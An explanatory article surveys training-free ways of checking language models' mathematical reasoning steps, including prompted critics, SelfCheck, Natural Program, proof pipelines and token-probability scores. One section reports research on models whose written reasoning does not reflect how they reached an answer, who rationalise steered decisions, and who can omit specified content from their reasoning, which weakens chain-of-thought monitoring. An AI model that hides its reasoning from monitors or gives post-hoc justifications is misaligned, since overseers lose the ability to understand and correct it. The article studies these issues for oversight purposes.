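# Checking the reasoning steps of language models without training a verifier

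## Checking reasoning one step at a time

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each according to probabilities computed from the text so far. Given a mathematics problem, it usually writes a worked solution before it states an answer. Researchers first got models to do this by prompting them for intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and developers later trained models to do it unprompted. A *reasoning step* is one segment of a written solution, usually a paragraph or a single deduction. A *verifier* is a model, formula or program that scores a step or a whole solution for correctness. People use verifiers to find where a solution went wrong and to choose among several attempts. Some also run them while the model is still writing, to steer it away from wrong lines of reasoning.

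A short trigonometry problem shows what there is to check. It comes from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts marked the earliest error, published by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote a solution that runs like this, with the steps numbered from 0:

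- Step 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3: cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Step 2 is wrong. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but the formula for that symmetry is cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The step uses cos(180° − θ), which equals −cos θ, so it flips the sign from cos 208° ≈ −0.883 to cos(−28°) ≈ 0.883. This leads to n = 28, but the right answer is 360 − 208 = 152.

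The boundary between reasoning steps is a convention. Models tend to separate steps with blank lines, but some insert one after every clause and others hardly use them. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed the line breaks and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones between logical steps. The resulting solutions averaged about five steps on school problems and seven to nine on olympiad problems.

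### Right answers above wrong steps

An answer key would have caught the cosine solution, because its final answer is wrong too. Plenty of faulty solutions end in the right place. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training to look for errors in solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, half of them solutions whose final answers were correct. Among that correct half, the share with at least one wrong step climbed steeply with difficulty:

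| Problem set | Level | Right-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The increase appeared for every model, and no single model stood out as the main cause. The annotation method affects the size of the numbers. The experts counted a missing justification as an error, so some of those 259 solutions may contain a gap but no false statement. They also discarded about 30% of all solutions because the annotators could not agree, and disagreement was most common on the hard problems.

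Other studies also find that correct answers often come with unsound reasoning, though the rates vary widely. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human checkers found sound reasoning behind 49.6% of 117 correct answers to olympiad-type problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues that found lower rates on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 had the right final answer, its whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for o3-mini.

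*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 55.4% of correct GSM8K answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while the ProcessBench experts found 3.5% on the same problem set. The models differ, but ProcessBench also included small ones. Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of "flawed", which in the 2026 paper means scoring below 0.8 on the paper's own measure. Newer models are much better at mathematics than the ones behind all these figures, so none of the figures is a current error rate. Checking only the final answer still cannot show whether an earlier step was wrong.

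*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to the correct answer from working that does not support it. Luck is a poor explanation for these jumps when the answer could be any integer from 0 to 999. To see where the answer came from, the researchers made the model give only a final answer, with no working, and looked at its top few candidates. The correct answer was often among them, especially for problems whose written solutions contained such a jump. It seems the model could reach the answer without the derivation, perhaps from memory, and jumped to it when its argument failed.

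### Valid steps and promising steps

A reasoning step can be good in two senses, and verifiers differ in which one they measure. A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the previous steps, and *promising* if a solution that continues from it is likely to reach the right answer.

Step 3 of the cosine solution is valid by itself, since cosine is an even function and cos(−28°) does equal cos 28°. But it is hopeless, because anyone who continues from it without going back will give the wrong answer, 28. A step that contains a false claim is still promising if the model tends to reach the right answer anyway, as it may when it doesn't need the derivation. A step that restates an earlier result is valid but brings nobody closer to the answer.

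A computer can estimate a step's promise without a human reading the step. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to have a model finish the solution several times from a given step and check whether it reaches the right answer. The estimate depends on the model as well as the step, since a stronger model might recover from step 2 where a weak one would not.

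Validity is also hard to judge after the first mistake. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a step that computes x = 2 when x is 3. Later steps may apply algebra correctly to the wrong value. Two annotators following the same instructions could disagree about whether those steps are correct, because the algebra is right but the results are false. ProcessBench avoids this disagreement by using the *first-error task*. For a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, the verifier must return the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the cosine solution, the right output is 2, so step 3 doesn't need a label.

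### Trained verifiers and training-free ones

A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from examples with step labels to score each reasoning step. An outcome reward model learns from the correctness of final answers and scores a solution as a whole. *Training-free* verification uses existing models and tools without fitting any parameters to judge steps. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the training-free methods into three families by where the judgement comes from.

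**The model's response.** One can ask a general language model whether the steps are right and read its reply. A model used this way is called a *prompted critic*. Zheng and colleagues gave the cosine solution to QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model built for long reasoning. It worked through the paragraphs in order and expressed doubt about step 2. It then tested the claimed identity at θ = 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and returned the answer 2. Other methods in this family give the model a different task. SelfCheck, for instance, has the model regenerate each step and then compares the new version with the original.

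Before it emits a token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. One way to check a step is to ask the model "Is this step correct?" and read the probability of "Yes" without generating a reply. The probability of this *verdict token* serves as an estimate of the model's confidence that the step is right. The RAP method uses this probability to guide its search through possible solutions. Another way is to skip the question and look at the probabilities the model gave the tokens of the step itself, on the theory that low probabilities suggest an error.

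**An external tool** does the checking. One line of Python that evaluates cos 208° and cos(−28°) is enough to check step 2 of the cosine solution. For arguments that do not reduce to arithmetic, a method called DTV translates the solution into the language of Isabelle, a *proof assistant* (a program that checks every inference in a formal proof). A language model usually writes the Python or Isabelle code.

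The families overlap, and they also resemble some trained verifiers. RAP both prompts the model with a question and reads a probability. GenRM, another method in the survey, reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in much the same way, but its developers trained the model to verify, so it is not training-free. A method counts as training-free if no one fitted parameters to the job of judging, whatever form its output takes.

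### From step scores to a chosen answer

Many uses need one number for a whole solution, and Wei and colleagues list three common ways to get it from the step scores: multiply them, take the lowest, or take the last. The choice can determine whether a solution passes. Suppose a verifier gives the four cosine steps 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.90. The product is about 0.08 and the minimum is 0.10, so the solution fails under either rule. It passes if only the last score, 0.90, is used. Taking the last score makes sense only if each score already accounts for all the steps before it, as an estimate of promise does.

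Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36, while three steps at 0.95 and one at 0.50 give 0.43, so the short solution ranks higher even though one of its steps is as likely to be wrong as right. Taking the minimum score instead ranks the long solution higher, 0.95 against 0.50. The product is the probability that every step is right only if the scores have good *calibration*, meaning that, for example, 80% of the steps rated 80% likely to be correct are correct. Each score must also be the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones were.

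With solution scores in hand, one can choose among attempts. The baseline that needs no verifier is *majority voting*: sample several solutions and take the most common final answer. *Best-of-N* samples N solutions and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Weighted voting lies between them and adds up the scores behind each answer. In symbols, for final answers a₁ … a_N with solution scores w₁ … w_N, and with 1(·) equal to 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise:

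- majority voting picks the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a);
- weighted voting picks the a that maximises Σ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a);
- best-of-N picks the aᵢ with the largest wᵢ.

Suppose five attempts at the cosine problem end in 28, 28, 28, 152 and 152, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. Majority voting returns 28, which is wrong. Best-of-N returns 152, and so does weighted voting, by 1.5 to 0.4. If the verifier mistakenly gives the second attempt 0.95, best-of-N switches to 28, because it depends only on the highest score. Weighted voting still returns 152, by 1.5 to 1.15.

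*Guided search* uses the verifier earlier, while the model is still writing the solution. The model proposes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores them, and the model continues from the best one. Beam search is a version that keeps several partial solutions instead of one. After step 1 of the cosine solution, one candidate might be the false identity and another cos 208° = cos 152°. If the verifier scores the second higher, the model avoids the error. Promise is arguably a better measure than validity here, because a search that rewards only validity can fill up with true statements that don't help solve the problem.

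### Measuring a verifier

Accuracy makes a lenient verifier look better than it is, because most steps are correct. If 90% of steps are correct, a verifier that accepts 98% of the correct steps but catches only 10% of the wrong ones is still 89% accurate.

The remedy is to measure the two rates separately. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct items that the verifier accepts, here 98%, and the *true negative rate* is the share of wrong items that it catches, here 10%. Their average, the balanced accuracy, is 54, only slightly above the 50 that a verifier would score by approving everything. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × 98 × 10 / (98 + 10), or about 18. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller rate, and a verifier that approves everything scores 0. Zheng and colleagues call this measure F1, which can confuse readers who know F1 as the harmonic mean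 of precision and recall.

Some real verifiers are this lopsided. When prompted to act as a critic on Omni-MATH, Meta's Llama-3-70B accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions but located the error in 11.2% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 20.0. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B erred in the other direction, accepting 0.8% of the correct solutions, and scored 1.6.

A verifier's error rate per step differs from its error rate per solution. If its false alarms are independent, a verifier that accepts each correct step with probability 0.98 accepts a correct ten-step solution only about 82% of the time. ProcessBench scores by solution, and it gives credit on a flawed solution only if the verifier identifies the first wrong step.

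### The written text and the computation behind it

Every verifier described so far, trained or not, judges the text that the model wrote, which may not record the computation that produced the answer. A checker can still decide whether a proof is valid, or whether cos 208° equals cos(−28°), without knowing what happened inside the model. The difference matters when someone treats sound steps as evidence about how the model works, and so about what it will do on the next problem.

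Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point with its probability after the full text. If the two probabilities hardly differ even at the earliest cuts, the reasoning had little effect on the answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks with rewards for correct final answers only. By the end of training, the causal importance of the reasoning had fallen on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it was close to zero. They point out that reasoning that is easy to check may have no effect on the answer, and that reasoning that does affect it may be too vague to check. Where training raised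 accuracy by more than 50 points, the written reasoning became more important. A little training on good worked examples beforehand also helped.

Larger models show a milder version. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could predict the final answer from the internal activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B well before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. On hard science questions, the models seemed to be working the answer out as they wrote. That is fairly encouraging for step checking, which people mostly want for hard problems. Less encouragingly, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found in *Therefore I am. I Think* that a model's decision to call a tool could sometimes be predicted from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model often went on to give reasons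 for the new choice.

Models have quickly become able to do more without any written working. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests models before release, reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student around 40 minutes, compared with around six minutes for the best earlier model in the tests. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning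 when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

The trend looks likely to continue. An OpenAI team including Pachocki (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that unwritten reasoning improves as developers train base models to predict text better, and that some architecture changes also improve it. Where a model once had to write ten steps to solve a problem, a later model may write two, or only the answer, and a step verifier can score only the written steps.

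## The case for asking a model to check each step

A model that can solve a problem can usually also read a solution to it. People who favour prompted critics therefore argue that a model that knows trigonometry has the knowledge to see that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) is false, so one can simply ask it to check. This requires no step labels, whereas PRM800K, one of the public training collections that Wei and colleagues list, holds 800,000 of them. In *SelfCheck*, Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023) object that such extra data is inconvenient to get and restricts a verifier to particular subjects or formats.

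A critic also gives reasons, which a person can assess and a solver can act on, whereas a bare score of 0.10 helps neither much. Because the critic works in ordinary language, it can handle arguments that are hard to put into code. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mention claims about "all" or "some" cases, moral reasoning, and words like "likely". Finally, the prompt isn't tied to one model, so a developer can use it with a better model the day that model comes out.

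Early models approved almost every step when simply asked to check it. Much of the work on prompted critics has tried to overcome this problem.

### The direct question

The simplest design is to ask the model whether what it has just written is true or false. Wei and colleagues cite a 2022 method of this kind, self-evaluation, and a later one that uses the answers to guide a beam search. For step 2 of the cosine solution, the prompt would contain the problem, steps 0 to 2, and a question about whether step 2 is correct.

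Ling and colleagues tried a version of this on whole solutions, using GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They used six sets of problems: four in mathematics, one about dates, and one that involves joining the last letters of words. For each set they collected 50 sound and 50 faulty solutions. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, the model accepted 97% of the sound solutions and caught only 7% of the faulty ones. The average of the two rates is 52%, slightly above the 50% that would come from accepting every solution.

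Miao and colleagues suggest three reasons why models find it hard to check a step. The checker has to work out what the step does, find what it relies on and test it, all at once. Training text also contains less checking than solving. And the checker is likely to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the solution. Ling and colleagues put more weight on distraction, since most of the text before a given step is usually irrelevant to it.

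### Doing the step again

SelfCheck avoids asking for a verdict on the step. Regenerating the step and comparing the two versions takes four separate calls to the model:

1. It reads the problem and the solution up to the step, and describes in one short sentence what the step is for.
2. It picks out the earlier steps and the sentences of the problem that the step directly follows from.
3. Using only that description and those premises, it carries out the step afresh.
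4. It compares the new version with the original and answers that the new one supports it, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

On step 2 of the cosine solution, the first call might return "rewrites cos 208° as the cosine of another angle, using symmetry", and the second would pick step 1. The third call then receives only the equation cos 568° = cos 208° and the goal of rewriting its right-hand side. If it does this correctly, it gets cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°. The fourth call compares cos 152° with cos(−28°), which has the opposite sign, and returns "contradicts".

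Regeneration guards against the model accepting a step just because it looks plausible, since the model never sees the false identity while it is working. But the description can still include the identity. If the first call had returned "applies cos θ = cos(180° − θ)", the third would have followed that description and repeated the mistake. The prompt for the first call therefore requires a single brief sentence and forbids copying. The "not directly related" option covers cases such as simplifying an equation, where two correct versions may look different.

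Miao and colleagues turn the answers into a score for the whole solution. With c contradicted steps and u unrelated ones, the score is

w = 2σ(−c − 0.3u), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A solution with no failures scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while one unrelated step lowers it only to 0.85. The penalty is mild because the checks are often wrong. Supported steps add nothing to the score, so length alone cannot raise it. Each check assumes the earlier steps are correct, so step 3 of the cosine solution passes and the solution scores 0.54.

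Suppose again that three attempts end in 28 and two in the correct answer, 152. If SelfCheck finds the one bad step in each wrong attempt and passes both right ones, weighted voting returns 152, by 2.00 to 1.61. If it misses the error in just one of the wrong attempts, weighted voting returns 28, by 2.08 to 2.00.

The researchers tested SelfCheck on GSM8K, part of MATH, and MathQA, a set of multiple-choice problems. With two solutions per problem, the percentage of correct final answers changed as follows, from majority voting to voting with SelfCheck's weights:

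| Problem set | GPT-3.5 checks GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 checks GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 checks GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.7 → 74.3 | 87.1 → 86.9 | 87.1 → 88.1 |
| MathQA | 59.2 → 64.6 | 78.3 → 80.9 | 78.3 → 81.2 |
| MATH (part) | 35.8 → 38.0 | 47.9 → 51.3 | 47.9 → 48.9 |

When two solutions disagree, neither has a majority, so the baseline picks one at random. A checker can only help when exactly one of the two is right, which was the case for 23% of problems with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. The accuracy gain implies that SelfCheck chose the right solution in about 61% of such cases on GSM8K and about 70% on MathQA. Both rates are better than chance, but too low to rely on for any single solution. On the two easier datasets, GPT-3.5 checked GPT-4's solutions slightly better than GPT-4 itself did, probably because two different models share fewer mistakes.

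A smaller experiment, on 100 MathQA questions with GPT-3.5, tested how much each part of the method contributed. Asking the model directly about the whole solution gave a balanced accuracy of 55.0%, and asking directly about each step gave 57.2%. When the model first gathered the step's premises and then answered a direct question with only those in view, accuracy rose to 63.1%. The full method, which adds regeneration, reached 66.7%. On this small sample, narrowing what the model looked at helped more than regenerating the step.

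### Making each step cite its premises

Natural Program, the method that Ling and colleagues proposed, relies on that narrowing alone, and gets it by changing how the model writes the solution. The prompt has the model number the facts in the problem and then begin every step with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses. The cosine solution might start like this:

- #1. n is an integer between 0 and 180.
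- #2. cos n° = cos 568°.
- #3. What is n?
- #4 (by #2). Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos n° = cos 208°.
- #5 (by #4). Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos n° = cos(−28°).

To check step #5, the model receives #4, #5 and an instruction to double-check the reasoning and finish with yes or no. It runs this check three times, and the majority answer determines whether the step passes. The system keeps only the solutions whose steps all pass and chooses the final answer by majority vote among them. If no solution passes, it can return "unknown". Steps may use common knowledge that isn't in the premises, such as the number of days in November, but the checker should reject a step that gives November 29 days.

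GPT-3.5-turbo caught 54% of the faulty solutions with this method, up from 7%, but its acceptance of sound ones fell from 97% to 85%. The average of the two rates rose from 52% to 69%, and it reached 84% on GSM8K. The method did not help on the last-letters task, where every step depends on all the earlier ones and there is little to leave out.

Showing the checker only the cited statements and giving it a worked example of a check both helped. The average dropped to 57 when the checker was given every earlier statement, and to 53 when it was given only the cited ones but no worked example. Extra votes helped less. On a set of simple word problems, going from one vote per step to ten raised the share of faulty solutions caught from 38% to 40%.

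Final answers became slightly less accurate. Ling and colleagues attribute this mostly to the method discarding solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In one such solution, the model correctly calculates April's rainfall as 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches, but it cites only the premise that April had 0.35 inches less than March, not the premise that gives March's figure. Rejecting that step is right by the method's standard, although someone who only wants the answer would rather keep the solution. Ling and colleagues say they cared more about sound reasoning than about getting the highest possible score.

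Checking steps against their premises also did not catch a misreading of the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has after her parents give her more. GPT-3.5-turbo converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and later steps built on that number. The conversion follows from the cited premise if a penny is a unit of money, but the question is about coins.

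Miao and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that Natural Program can only check solutions written in its own format. SelfCheck can check solutions from any source.

### Arguing for and against the step

Logical Thoughts, or LoT, keeps the verdict but makes the model look for a fault before giving it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models through Logic*, took the idea from proof by contradiction. If P is the problem and T₁, T₂, … are the steps, then step Tᵢ follows from what came before when

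P ∧ T₁ ∧ … ∧ Tᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬Tᵢ

is contradictory, meaning that the problem and the earlier steps cannot all hold while Tᵢ is false.

The model writes two reviews of the step rather than proving a contradiction. One begins by calling the step true and the other by calling it false, and each gives reasons. In response to a further prompt, the model compares the reviews, quotes the relevant premises and supports the more plausible review. If it supports the one that calls the step false, it revises the step and rewrites the rest of the solution from there.

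This method uses the model's tendency to agree with its prompt. When told that a step is false, the model searches hard for the reason and may find an error it would otherwise have missed. The opposing review is meant to keep it from judging every step false.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which today is 10 April 1985, Jane has an appointment in three days, and the question is what the date was ten days ago. The model counted back from the appointment and arrived at 3 April. The objection was that it should have counted from today, which gives 31 March, and the model accepted the objection. The mistake is in step 4, which starts the count from 13 April, but the model had accepted steps 4 and 5 and rejected only step 6. The method therefore corrected the answer but would still have failed the first-error task.

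Zhao and colleagues also compared LoT with weaker versions of itself, using GPT-3.5 on GSM8K and on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. These are the percentages of correct final answers:

| Method | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 78.8 | 57.1 |
| "Double check" the step | 76.2 | 56.2 |
| Argument against the step only | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 80.2 | 60.6 |

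Asking the model to double-check did more harm than good, and only the pair of arguments improved results on both datasets. The full method raised GPT-4's score by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on AQuA.

The researchers also ran LoT on questions about dates, social situations, cause and effect, and several other subjects, which tests whether prompted checking works outside mathematics. Vicuna-33b, an open model, gained 10 points on the social questions and almost 16 on cause and effect. The stronger models gained much less. On the five non-mathematical tasks other than dates, GPT-3.5 stayed level on four and lost 2.5 points on the fifth. GPT-4 gained at most 1.2 points on any of them, though it had already reached 100% on two. The prompts can be used on other subjects without changes, but it is less clear that they help a strong model there.

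### One critique of the whole solution

The designs from 2023 use many calls. SelfCheck needs sixteen for the four steps of the cosine solution, and LoT needs at least three per step. These designs were meant to help models that could not check a solution in a single call. Models that reason at length before answering can do much of this work themselves, so a user can now give them the whole solution with numbered steps in one prompt and ask for the first wrong step. QwQ-32B-Preview checked the cosine solution this way and tried a numerical test without being told to.

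A critic that is given the whole problem is more likely to notice a misreading like the one about the pennies. But its input also includes the irrelevant text that Natural Program removed, so the check depends on the model's ability to ignore that text.

Clearly separating the steps also helps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters write solutions one step per call, with each step a single observation, calculation or deduction. Each model then checked a numbered list of its own steps for logical flaws, arithmetic mistakes and wrong assumptions, and returned the number of the first bad step with a reason. The system, Thought-ICS, deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left. For comparison, the same models wrote ordinary continuous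 solutions and quoted the passage where they thought the error was.

In this experiment the models worked only on solutions with wrong final answers, so they had to find an error but not decide whether there was one. When the solutions were split into separate steps, 60–80% of the cuts left an error-free beginning, compared with 30–45% for continuous text. A model restarting from an error-free beginning was two to four times as likely to reach the right answer. The larger models' choices clustered around the true first error, so they were not leaving error-free beginnings simply by always choosing step 1.

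The "true" first error was an estimate from three stronger models, which all agreed on the step only 51% of the time. The comparison between the two formats is therefore more reliable than either percentage. Part of the difference may also arise because a step number is easier to give precisely than a quotation.

Without outside help, the models were bad at judging whether a solution was wrong. With one self-check per round, they changed 10.9% of right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of wrong answers. Samanta and colleagues found that changing the answer had usually done harm if the model rejected a solution but could not name a bad step, or if it was still rejecting its own revisions when the rounds ran out. Restoring the original answer in those two cases partly fixed the problem and gave most of the models a net gain.

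### A report that the solver must answer

A critique is more useful if the solver has to respond to it. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a system in which the solver responds to critiques of its work on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school competition that requires full proofs. The same model acts as solver and critic, with different prompts.

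The verifier's prompt casts it as a strict grader and tells it to find problems without fixing them. This presumably keeps it from filling a hole in its own reasoning and then passing the proof as complete. It goes through the solution step by step, quotes the exact place where each problem occurs, and sorts the problems into two kinds:

- A critical error is a false statement or a logical fallacy. The verifier stops checking whatever depends on it but still examines independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases.
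- A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. The verifier assumes the conclusion and carries on, to see whether the rest would hold.

In the cosine solution, step 2 contains a critical error, so the verifier would not check step 3. If the solution had instead stated cos 208° = cos 152° without giving a reason, a strict grader might call that a gap and go on to check that n = 152 follows.

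The solver writes a proof and then gets a second call to improve it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft. The verifier then writes its report, and an optional extra call removes mistaken complaints. The solver corrects the proof or, if it disagrees with a complaint, rewrites the passage to make the misunderstanding less likely to happen again. The cycle repeats until the proof passes the verifier five times out of five or the system gives up on it.

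Requiring a proof to pass all five runs of a verifier catches more errors than taking a majority vote. Suppose the verifier detects a certain error in 40% of its runs, independently each time. A majority of five runs would catch it about 32% of the time, less often than a single run would. If one objection is enough to send the proof back, five runs catch it about 92% of the time. This may be partly why Ling and colleagues gained so little from more votes. The stricter rule also rejects more correct proofs, since a verifier that passes a correct proof 90% of the time will pass it five times in a row only 59% of the time. More runs also don't help with errors that the model never detects.

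With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 in both roles, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 competition, failing only on problem 6, in combinatorics. When the same models wrote 32 solutions each and picked their own best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, according to MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions. MathArena also ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

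This result is the strongest case for prompted checking among those from 2023 to 2025 described here. The same prompts worked with three companies' models, which supports the claim that critics carry over from model to model. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the verifier, because the system also gave the solver a second draft, many rounds of revision and several fresh starts, all of which used computation and could help by themselves. Huang and Yang did not measure the verifier separately. They report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags gaps that no mathematician would mind.

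### Proof-writing systems in 2026

Researchers have since extended the cycle of writing, checking and revising from competition problems to research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system that does this entirely in ordinary language, on anything from doctoral-level exercises to whole research papers. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) splits proof writing among specialised agents and uses ordinary programs for mechanical jobs such as finding literature and checking the structure of an output.

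*ReasFlow* (2026), a system for applied mathematics, plans a proof and then writes it lemma by lemma. A separate verifier agent checks each lemma for unsound logic, gaps and departures from the plan. It also flags steps that are correct but too weak, such as one that replaces a precise bound with a crude constant when the problem needs the precise bound. A check of validity alone would pass such a step, so the verifier also judges promise. Its developers still want a person to check the finished proof, because a proof written and checked entirely in ordinary language may contain errors.

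That worry is greatest for long proofs. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, systems that work only in ordinary language tend to miss subtle gaps when they judge their own long arguments. The paper's method, which resembles Natural Program, breaks a proof into its natural steps and extracts a structured record of each one, so that no step can be overlooked in the surrounding prose. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) goes further and pairs Rethlas, an agent that reasons in ordinary language, with Archon, an agent that rewrites the proofs in Lean 4 for a computer to check.

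## The case for reading token probabilities

A prompted critic uses most of its compute writing its critique, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about a single solution. People who favour reading token probabilities argue that these probabilities already contain a usable judgement, so the model often doesn't need to write one out.

Reading token probabilities for an existing text takes one forward pass, meaning a single run of the network, which gives the probabilities at every position. Writing a 300-token critique takes 300 passes, one after another. Token probabilities also give a graded result, whereas a critic that just answers "correct" gives the same answer for a step it would accept 51% of the time and one it would accept 99% of the time. Ranking candidates or weighting votes requires that distinction.

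Researchers read the probabilities of the words in a step, the probability of a verdict token, and the probability that a larger model assigns to a small model's text.

### Confidence in the step's own words

In step 2 of the cosine solution, the model wrote "180" in a formula where "360" belonged. Suppose it had given "180" a probability of 0.5 and "360" a probability of 0.4. The near-tie would be a warning that something might be wrong at that point. The usual way to turn such numbers into a score for a step with tokens t₁ … tₙ is the mean log-probability:

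ℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ).

Dividing by n keeps long steps from scoring lower just because they have more tokens, but it also makes a single uncertain token harder to detect. If the other nineteen tokens of the step each had probability 0.99, the average (the exponential of ℓ) would be 0.96, and the step would look safe.

Other measures look at the whole distribution at each position, whichever token the model went on to pick. With Pᵢ(j) for the probability of token j at position i, and V for the size of the vocabulary, they are:

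- entropy, Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Pᵢ(j) log Pᵢ(j), which is low when one token dominates;
- token confidence, Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j), summed over the k most probable tokens only;
- self-certainty, −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · Pᵢ(j)), which averages over all positions and the entire vocabulary, and is 0 when every token is equally likely.

Because of the minus sign in front of the log-probabilities, token confidence is high when one token dominates: the other candidates then have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. Three candidates at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token confidence of 3.08 and an entropy of 0.11, while candidates at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a token confidence of 1.11 and an entropy of 1.09. If the model picked one of the candidates at 0.01, the mean log-probability would fall sharply, but the entropy and the token confidence would not change.

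These measures are weak at picking a solution when used alone. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, had small models write 8, 16 or 32 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest self-certainty. This method was less accurate than majority voting in 24 of 30 comparisons. Ranking the solutions by self-certainty and giving higher-ranked ones a larger vote was slightly better than plain majority voting in most cases.

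### Three statistics for one step

The method LeCo tries to solve the dilution problem. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Correctness Without Prompting Makes LLM Efficient Reasoner*, point out that most tokens in a step are common words that the model predicts easily, while the ones that matter, such as the numbers in a calculation, tend to have lower probabilities. They therefore combine three statistics:

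- the average probability of the step's tokens;
- a divergence penalty, ln(KL^0.3 + 1), where KL measures how unevenly the probabilities are spread over the step's tokens (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread);
- the average probability of the step's first three tokens, which they call the transition score.

The step's score is the average plus the transition score minus the penalty. Take a step of five tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3. The average is 0.72, the transition score is 0.78 and the penalty is 0.38, so the step scores 1.12. Five tokens at 0.72 each have the same average but no penalty, and they score 1.44. The exponent of 0.3 makes the penalty very sensitive to small divergences. In the first case, it increases the divergence from 0.08 to 0.47 before the logarithm is taken.

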